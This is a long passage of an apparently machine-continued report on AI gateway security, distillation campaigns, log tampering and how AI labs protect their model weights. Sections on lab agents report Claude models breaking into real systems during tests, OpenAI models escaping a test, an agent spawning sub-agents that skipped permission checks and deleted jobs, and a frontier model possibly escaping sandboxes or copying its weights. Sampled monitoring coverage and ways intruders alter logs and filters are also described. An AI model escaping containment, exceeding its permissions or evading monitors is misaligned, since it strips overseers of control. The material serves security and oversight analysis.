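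NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning issued on 8 September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their AI development. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale here and to the use of hidden routes to get around American companies' terms and regional restrictions.

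The routes include services much like the hosted routers described earlier. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and "third-party aggregators" that hid details of the user, and through Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another, which is the same failover that ordinary companies want from a gateway.

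China rejected the accusation the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, says American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and threatens countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry telling the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

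A more specific reply had come in July, when US officials first accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 model to train its Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable was released publicly on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Several AI experts also complained that the officials had given no evidence, and argued that using a model's answers isn't intellectual property theft because nobody owns the copyright in them.

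Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Xian's point is a good answer to any claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is a weaker answer to the agencies' later claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3, because a team could collect thousands of answers in a few days and use them in the last stage of training.

Some dates in the agencies' warning also look doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the warning doesn't make that clear. Its list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published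 openly. These problems are a reason not to rely on every detail of the warning, but they don't refute its main accusation, which fits what several AI companies had reported separately.

Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders can't easily measure the contribution of each, because a student model's weights don't show which answers it was trained on.

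The six companies are accused of collecting the models' answers, though US officials have used words such as "steal" and "heist", which can suggest that someone copied the models themselves. The agencies do not say that the companies used keys stolen from other firms' gateways. The companies may have had little need for stolen keys, since resellers and bulk subscriptions were available.

A thief could still use a stolen gateway key to collect a model's answers for training. Requests for a few billion tokens, spread over several weeks, might not stand out in the traffic of a gateway as busy as PayPal's. The thief could keep training on the answers even after the owner cancelled the key.

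## What happens to logging and monitoring when a gateway is compromised?

A company that suspects someone has misused its AI models will usually check the gateway's logs first. But an intruder who broke into the gateway may have copied or changed those logs, or avoided being recorded in them, so the company also needs records from a system the intruder couldn't reach.

### What a gateway records

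According to *Getting Started with UI Logs*, LiteLLM's gateway by default adds a row to its database for every request, whether or not the call succeeds. Each row contains the request's cost, token count, key and team. It saves prompts and answers only if an administrator turns this on, which takes one change on a settings page.

A company may leave storage of prompt text off because prompts can contain customers' personal data. It can also turn storage on but exempt one team, whose log entries then show cost and identity but no text. These settings apply only to the gateway's own database. Any outside logging service connected to the gateway still receives the text unless someone restricts that separately, so a company that turns off storage to protect privacy could still be sending the same prompts to a supplier.

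In the paid edition, teams can send their logs to different places. LiteLLM's *Team/Key Based Logging* gives the example of two teams that each use their own Langfuse project and a third that has logging turned off to comply with European privacy law. A single virtual key can also have its own destination, which replaces the company's default. Security staff who watched only the default destination wouldn't see that key's traffic.

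A team's administrator can add or remove the team's logging destinations, and so can the administrators of the gateway and of the organisation the team belongs to. Only the gateway's administrator can remove them all in one step. Ordinary users can't change them.

Administrators also decide how long to keep the records. LiteLLM never deletes old rows unless someone sets a limit, and the example limit in its manual is seven days. The attacker who poisoned LiteLLM's October release had entered the company's systems eleven days earlier, so a seven-day limit would already have deleted any record of the first few days.

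Content filters, such as LiteLLM's guardrails, attach at the same point in the traffic. LiteLLM can save their results in each request's row. According to Chen and colleagues, Cloudflare's gateway scans requests for categories the customer picks, such as financial information or social security numbers. The customer decides whether a match blocks the request or only raises an alert. The log entry shows which category matched and what the gateway did. Cloudflare also keeps an audit log of who created, changed or deleted a stored provider key.

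### Logs full of prompts and secrets

If a company saves full prompts, its logs contain whatever its staff and agents have sent to a model, such as contracts, source code and sometimes passwords. LiteLLM masks text that looks like a known kind of token before it saves a prompt in its database. This should catch most provider keys, which have recognisable formats. It would probably miss a password in an ordinary sentence, and it does not hide medical records or details of unannounced products.

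The clearest public example of such a leak is from DeepSeek, a model developer. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found that it had left a database of its logs open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Any visitor could have changed the database as well as read it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

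The evidence about gateways is weaker. One of the LiteLLM flaws that attackers used in 2026 let them read the gateway's database, which also stores prompts if the company has chosen to save them. No company appears to have reported losing prompts this way. LiteLLM first attributed the October attack to a GitHub token leaked through a server's logs. That explanation was mistaken, but it suggests that LiteLLM's staff thought a log could contain a token.

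A company that sends its logs to a supplier also depends on the supplier's security. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which provided analytics for OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the attacker exported a dataset that may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The dataset contained no prompts, passwords, payment details or API keys. Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, writes that the attack began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers.

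The damage was limited mainly because OpenAI had given Mixpanel data about visits to a website, not the traffic to its models. A breach of a logging service that received full prompts would have exposed much more. Even so, the stolen data was a partial list of people with access to OpenAI developer accounts, which would help an attacker trick them into revealing their keys. OpenAI warned users about this, stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. OpenAI received the affected dataset 16 days after Mixpanel noticed the attack, so it couldn't tell users exactly what they had lost before then.

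Logging suppliers can hold credentials as well as records. In November 2023 Sumo Logic, which stores and analyses companies' logs, found that someone had used a stolen credential to access its Amazon Web Services account. It advised customers to replace their Sumo Logic keys and any credentials for other systems that they had stored with the company.

### Calls that never pass through the gateway

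A thief who copies a provider key out of a gateway can use it from any computer. The requests go straight to the provider, so the gateway has no record of them. Its filters and spending limits don't apply either, and the company's own logs look normal.

Stolen keys are usually used this way, and the best-documented case is Microsoft's. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a foreign group had stolen keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, including several American companies. It said the group used the keys to offer other people access to the models, along with tools for producing images that Azure OpenAI was supposed to refuse. Microsoft discovered the activity in July 2024. In February 2025 it named four people it accused of developing the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that users of the group's service had made sexual images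 of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft cancelled the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and got a court's permission to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, so the case isn't evidence of a break-in at a gateway. It does show how stolen keys weaken a provider's monitoring, because the requests arrived under the accounts of legitimate, paying customers. A customer who checked only its own applications' logs would not have seen those requests.

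A company can notice calls missing from its gateway's logs by comparing the gateway's token totals with the provider's. If the gateway records 40 million tokens in a day and the provider charges for 55 million, something else used the other 15 million, possibly a thief or an old application that still has its own copy of the key. The comparison works best if only the gateway is supposed to use that key and if the gateway, like PayPal's, also records requests that break off halfway. The company can learn how much a thief used this way, but it can't recover the thief's prompts.

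### Changing the filters or the records

An intruder with the master key can also change what the gateway saves. LiteLLM's manual describes how an administrator can stop saving requests or errors, delete records sooner, redirect a team's logs, or leave the filters' results out of the logs. An administrator can also replace the filters. Someone who controls the database could presumably edit old rows too, since ordinary database rows have no built-in protection against editing.

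These capabilities are all documented, but no public report describes an intruder changing a gateway's logs or filters. The attackers that researchers have observed mostly wanted keys or computing power. The lack of reports is less reassuring than it would be for stolen keys, because charges from a stolen key eventually appear on a bill, while a company might never notice that a log was edited.

The nearest example is from LiteLLM's build system, where the October intruder deleted records of the attack. Jensen and Wang could still investigate by reviewing what the intruder had done on other internal systems.

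An accident at Anthropic shows how long a bad setting can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant only for internal use was applied to the platforms where outside contractors rate the company's models. The setting turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also turned off the records of anything the filters would have flagged, so nobody received an alert. The filters and records were off from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 50,000 people.

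Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations themselves. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and most of the others from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

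A gateway that runs the filters and also keeps their results has the same weakness as these platforms, although they weren't a gateway and no intruder was involved. One change can turn off both a filter and the alarm that would have revealed that the filter was off.

### Which records survive

The table compares four kinds of record after a break-in.

| Record | Does it include calls made directly with a stolen provider key? | Can someone who controls the gateway change it? |
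|---|---|---|
| The gateway's own database | No | Yes |
| A copy at a logging service | No | New entries, yes; old entries only if the gateway's login allows it |
| The provider's usage and billing records | Yes, as totals | No |
| Prompts and answers that the provider keeps | Yes | No |

A copy of the logs is safest if the gateway has no login for the place that stores it. Elastic's *LiteLLM Integration* describes two arrangements. In the first, Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, connects to the gateway only to collect its usage records and its audit log of administrative changes. An intruder on the gateway could feed Elastic false entries from then on, but wouldn't find a password there for deleting the old ones. In the second, the gateway writes its logs to Amazon storage and Elastic reads them from there. The gateway then needs a credential for the storage, and if that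 credential can also delete files, the intruder can erase the history.

The provider's records are the hardest for an intruder to reach, but the provider may not keep them for long, and under some customer agreements it stores no prompts at all. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of an Anthropic document, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because criminals have used stolen accounts and keys to attack the customers who owned them. Anthropic says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

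A customer whose provider keeps no logs has less to lose if the provider is breached, but if someone steals the customer's key, the bill may be the only record of what happened.

Stored records don't guarantee quick discovery, either. The same Anthropic report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) adds that Anthropic reviewed its logs to check what the contractors had done. The dates and the involvement of a vendor suggest this may be the Mythos incident Bloomberg reported in April.

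### Many people behind one account

Even when nobody has stolen anything, a gateway makes it harder for the provider to detect and stop misuse. For example, a company might send the requests of 10,000 employees through one provider account. If one employee asks thirty worrying questions over a month, those questions are scattered among millions of ordinary ones. A provider that notices them may not be able to tell whether they came from one person or thirty, and blocking the account would cut off everyone.

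Providers therefore ask for an identifier for each end user. In its documentation, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable "safety identifier" and suggests making it by hashing, or scrambling, the person's username or email address. Anthropic accepts a user identifier, which should be random or hashed, and asks customers not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers. Because each person keeps the same identifier, the provider can connect that person's requests and act against one user instead of the whole account.

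Only the company can match a code to an employee. If the gateway holds the only list that connects the two and an intruder deletes it, the provider still has the code, but nobody can tell whose it is.

These identifiers work much better for catching a misbehaving employee than an intruder. An intruder who uses a stolen provider key directly can leave the identifier out or invent one. An intruder who controls the gateway can attach any employee's code to any request, so an investigation might begin with the wrong person. LiteLLM has an option to overwrite an application's identifier with its own code, but this doesn't help if the intruder controls the gateway.

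### Networks that resell access

A reseller can also hide a customer by spreading that customer's requests over many accounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that create accounts in bulk, supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks, sell fake identities, or resell unused allowances from real subscriptions. Proxy servers then relay customers' requests through accounts that look legitimate.

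Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of this kind that resold access to Claude and, according to the company, helped three Chinese AI labs collect answers for training. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company saw all of it.

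Anthropic attributes the activity as follows:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations in February.

The networks made monitoring harder but didn't prevent it. Anthropic says it connected accounts through shared payment methods, matching patterns and coordinated timing, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. But this required searching across many accounts, since a single request could look harmless. The published figures cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses.

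Anthropic responded by building tools to look for coordinated accounts and sharing technical clues with other labs and cloud providers. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the networks had exploited most often. These measures may push more resellers towards stolen keys, because a real company's account has already passed the checks and has a normal history.

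### How AI labs log their own agents

AI labs face a similar problem inside their own networks, where agents write code and run experiments. Anthropic has published the most about how it monitors its agents. OpenAI also has models review its internal agents' work.

The February 2026 risk report from Anthropic listed several kinds of monitoring, including automatic checks of how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, and reviews of proposed code changes. The automatic checks are "offline", which means that a second model reads the agent's records after it has acted. The August report gave figures for how much of the traffic these checks covered, which ai.rud.is summarises:

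| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning that include tool use | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other internal traffic that includes tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second model saw only the agent's output for the first two kinds of traffic, but saw both the prompt and the output for the other three. Another program then removed false alarms, and about 50 cases a week went to human reviewers.

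The weak point was the 0.2% row, which included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

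Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. This was possible because the records had been kept for months, which is a good argument for storing far more than anyone can review at the time.

In another case, Anthropic had no monitoring record to search because it didn't log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm it.

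Anthropic says new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. In the August report, as thezvi quotes it, the company acknowledged that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees". At the end of that month it said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

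It is much less clear whether labs keep these records apart from the systems their agents use. Anthropic says it aims to centralise logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. A central store could keep an agent from changing the record of its own work, but only if neither the agent nor anyone who steals its credentials has permission to edit the store. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published who has that permission.

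Anthropic has admitted that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, which it describes only in the unredacted report. It also redacts its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That reason is sensible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging whether an intruder who took over one of the company's agents could also turn off that agent's monitoring.

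## Which separations do AI labs say they use?

The leading AI labs say they keep their model weights apart from their everyday systems and credentials. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this.

### RAND's five security levels

Labs and their critics often rate security from SL1 to SL5. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out these levels in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and defined each level by the strongest attackers it should stop.

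| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of those attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
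| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels help clarify vague security claims. A lab that calls its weights "highly protected" could mean that they are safe from criminals or from foreign spies, who are far harder to stop. Nevo and colleagues also recommended many of the measures that labs now list, such as keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them. They expected that reaching SL5 would take years more work and help from governments.

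The resources in the table are based on people doing most of the work. AI agents such as those that ran on ARTEX have since made break-ins cheaper. An attacker with $10,000 can probably do more now than in 2024, so a lab that barely met a level then may no longer meet it.

### Anthropic's ten controls

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that it said were in force. They protect the weights of models that need "ASL-3" safeguards, the stricter set the company applies to its more dangerous models. Anthropic had already announced some of them in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people.

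Anthropic uses several controls that make it harder to steal a working login. Employees log in with a physical security key, which doesn't work on a fake login page. Their computers run only software that Anthropic has approved, and only company-managed computers can log in to systems containing weights.

Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic's systems reject a sensitive operation if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even when the credential is valid. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. An employee who wants access to weights needs a second employee's approval.

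Anthropic's other controls make the weights harder to move. It isolates networks of different sensitivity, so an intruder in a less important system can't easily reach a more important one. Its cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. It caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems and collects its security logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual patterns.

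These controls would work well against a thief who collects credentials with malware and then tries them from another computer, as someone apparently did after LiteLLM's October release. They would work less well if the malware kept running on an approved computer, because its requests would come from the right device and network. A list of approved software might not stop a poisoned Python package either, because the package is run by Python, which developers need. The second employee's approval and the cap on outgoing data would then matter most.

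Anthropic added to these controls in the spring. In early April it made security the whole company's first priority, ahead of research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic listed the results in August:

- Fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data.
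- Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- The company has retired some old configurations and shared internal services.

The first of these is the most relevant to gateways, because credentials for a program with permanent access to weights would be valuable to an attacker who found them in a gateway. The second suggests that at least some clusters previously allowed outgoing traffic by default.

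Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the same ten controls, but ai.rud.is points out that the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which.

### How a cap on outgoing data buys time

Model weights are much larger than most of the things thieves steal, so a cap on transfer speed can delay their theft by days. A file of *S* bytes contains 8*S* bits. Over a connection that carries *b* bits a second, the time to copy it is

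*t* = 8*S* / *b*

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits a second and 800,000 seconds at 10 megabits a second.

| File | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One-megabyte document | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.8 seconds |
| 140-gigabyte model | About 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| One-terabyte model | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
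| Three-terabyte model | 40 minutes | 28 days |

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the last row is probably closest to a frontier model. Anthropic hasn't published the speed its cap allows.

A bandwidth cap works best with logins that expire quickly. At Anthropic, a stolen privileged login should last an hour at most. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy 4.5 terabytes in that hour, which might be a whole model. At 10 megabits a second, the thief would get 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte file, before needing to log in again.

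The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. The October intruder was inside LiteLLM's systems for eleven days, which would have been long enough to copy a terabyte even at the slower speed.

A lab can't put such a tight cap on the servers that answer its customers. PayPal's gateway alone handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day, or about 800 gigabytes of text at four bytes a token. A 10-megabit-per-second connection carries only 108 gigabytes a day. Labs with millions of users presumably set the tightest caps around storage and training systems, and have to watch their public servers in other ways.

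A cap also doesn't protect small secrets. A provider key or a page of notes on training methods is a few kilobytes at most, and would take almost no time to transfer at either speed.

### What the other labs have published

OpenAI gave its most specific account in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to the storage holding research weights required approval from more than one person. The storage had a private connection to OpenAI's environment instead of an address on the open internet, and the research environment could send data only to a list of approved destinations. An internal service granted access for limited periods. The post is good evidence of OpenAI's approach but weak evidence of its current settings, because the company has grown a lot since then.

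The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. The framework did not list the controls that would meet these targets.

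Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would limit access to a core research team and add protection against theft if a model reached the "high" risk category. In August 2025, a month after its second key leak, xAI wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it named few of the measures behind that claim.

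The table gives the status of each measure according to the lab concerned.

| Measure | Lab | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks for systems of different sensitivity | Anthropic | In force |
| Approval by a second person for access to weights | Anthropic; OpenAI (2024) | In force |
| Short-lived access | Anthropic, with hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts; OpenAI (2024) | In force |
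| Restricted storage for weights | Anthropic; OpenAI (2024) | In force |
| A cap on the speed of outgoing data | Anthropic | In force |
| Outgoing traffic blocked unless approved | Anthropic; OpenAI (2024) | In force |
| A core team's access only, for high-risk models | Meta (2025) | Planned, if a model reaches that category |
| New methods of much stronger security | Anthropic | Planned; early research under way |
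| SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | Google DeepMind (2025) | Recommended |

The research on new methods consists of two "moonshot" projects that Anthropic had begun by April 2026.

Anthropic's long list doesn't show that it is safer than the other labs. Google has defended its networks against state hackers for well over a decade and may publish less about how it does so.

### The Cathedral test

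A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 tested some of these barriers. Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, used AI agents to break in in less than 12 hours, as part of a programme through which Anthropic rewards researchers who report security flaws. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents got in through flaws in business programs that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether stored tokens of the kind that gateways hold played a part.

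Some of the Slack messages the agents reached were about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the affected sales, personnel and IT systems also contained business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. It said they contained no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

Both companies have an interest in how people read the result. In its draft, Cathedral called the result "a wake-up call for every company in America" and described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around valuable American technology. Cathedral sells such defences, and at least three federal agencies have hired it, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if a group of young founders could do this, Chinese hackers might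 soon be able to as well.

Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had followed good practice by accessing as little data as possible.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, reports that he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk almost everywhere and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

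Stamos's reading fits the evidence better than either company's. Anthropic's own software held up for several days, and the agents reached business data rather than weights, as expected if the networks are properly isolated. But a hostile intruder might have gone further, since Slack messages can contain passwords or explain how other systems work.

Anthropic switched off the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. This dealt with these flaws, but not with the general problem of trusting suppliers. 凤凰网 also reports that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional business software such as Slack.

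Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had this kind of trouble. Yildirim mentions that self-described ethical hackers exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in September.

### Where the labs stand

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop most criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, the roughly ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

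This puts the ASL-3 target at roughly RAND's SL3, except for a gap in its coverage of insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to cover. The gap also matters for stolen credentials, because a thief using such an insider's login on that person's own computer could look much like the insider and would face fewer obstacles than an ordinary outsider.

In August Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop the most capable states and insiders. It expects the problem to get harder. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, this is because labs keep adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, AI improves attackers' skills faster than defences improve, and stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as labs get better at preventing distillation. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say its rivals are no better protected, but no obvious reason to understate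 its own security.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry than it has achieved itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, puts its industry-wide recommendations and the company's own roadmap in different chapters. After the February revision, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations included SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

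Some people think even SL4 is too low. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will involve, pointed out that SL4 would withstand a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones. The weights of a model that could greatly accelerate AI research would very likely be a top priority. The counter-argument is mostly practical, since a lab that waited for SL5 might have to stop work for years while less careful competitors continued.

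Security has at least begun to affect release dates. Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next model and might delay it further if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is mainly meant to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking, so it may do little to protect weights.

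### Keeping credentials away from agents

An agent can't leak a credential that it never holds, even if someone tricks it. Anthropic now uses this principle in its cybersecurity tests, after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during several of them. By default, each test should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and someone has to verify this setup before every test.

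Anthropic says it follows these practices, and it has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. Something outside the sandbox has to add the key to each request, which is essentially what a gateway does.

Labs have described similar arrangements in the coding tools they sell. *Beyond permission prompts*, an October 2025 post by Anthropic, explained that the web version of Claude Code keeps a user's GitHub credentials out of the agent's sandbox. The agent presents a substitute credential with narrow permissions to a proxy. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the part of the project it is allowed to, and then attaches the real token. OpenAI's documentation for the cloud version of its Codex agent described a simpler method, in which secrets are available during machine setup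 but are removed before the agent starts work.

Claude Code's arrangement protects the real token from the agent, but not from an intruder who takes over the proxy. LiteLLM lost its GitHub token in much the same way. The checks still help if the token has narrow permissions, because a thief can then do much less with it.

Much less is public about the agents that labs' own staff use. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Claude Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. It also said that mistakes in its training and testing sandboxes might let a model as capable as Mythos escape. It ran its most autonomous internal agents either in a sandbox or with a program that blocks risky actions, and thought Mythos could probably get past at least one of these.

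In the same document, Anthropic assessed what would happen if Mythos tried to copy its own weights out of the company. It rated weight security, other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together as only a "weak" safeguard against this. It relied more on evidence that the model was unlikely to try, and on its view that an escaped copy could do only limited harm. Some of the stricter network controls took effect during or after that spring, so the rating may have been too low by August. However, more capable models have also arrived since then.

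Anthropic tests some of its barriers automatically. For example, if two machines aren't supposed to communicate, a program checks that they can't before a change to the infrastructure takes effect. This is a good defence against an engineer who gives a role extra permissions to fix a problem quickly and forgets to remove them.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, Rep. Casar's office said the company hadn't fully answered some questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

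No leading lab appears to have said whether its staff and agents use a gateway, or to have described one. In its August post, Anthropic mentions new controls on "our internal inference", meaning its use of models inside the company, which suggests that many internal requests to models pass through a common system. Anthropic doesn't explain in the post which credentials that system holds, or whether its administrators can also reach the weights. Readers could judge the danger of pooled credentials at a lab much better from these details than from a general list of controls.

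### What laws and voluntary commitments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

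Under the code, a developer first names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include non-state outsiders and insiders. It then adopts measures to stop them, including strong login checks, encryption of stored weights, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and regular reviews of which people and programs have access. The code also suggests limiting how fast programs with access can send data out.

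The code covers a credential in a lab's internal gateway if the credential gives access to unreleased weights. It doesn't cover a customer's gateway, because the duties fall on the model's developer. The company that sells the lab its personnel software has no duties under the code either, but the lab would still have to prevent that software from being used to reach the weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The law doesn't prescribe separate networks, approval by two people or any other control, and it doesn't mention gateway credentials. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, according to its *Voluntary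 Commitments* page.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal legislation would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights. This is a clear improvement because the authorities could act sooner, and a theft may cause harm long after it happens. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to an unreleased model's answers, as in the Mythos incident, would normally go unreported unless it led to serious harm.

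The White House commitments are voluntary and still lack detail. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could cover access to weights, the credentials in internal gateways and the business software that Cathedral exploited. Auditors could then check controls that the public knows about only from the labs' own descriptions.

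## Is it safer to pool keys in a gateway, and how do deployers limit the damage?

A company that moves its provider keys into a gateway will usually leak keys less often, but a break-in at the gateway exposes its keys for every provider at once. Whether pooling is safer overall depends mostly on how well the company protects the gateway and how quickly it cancels stolen keys.

### The case for pooling

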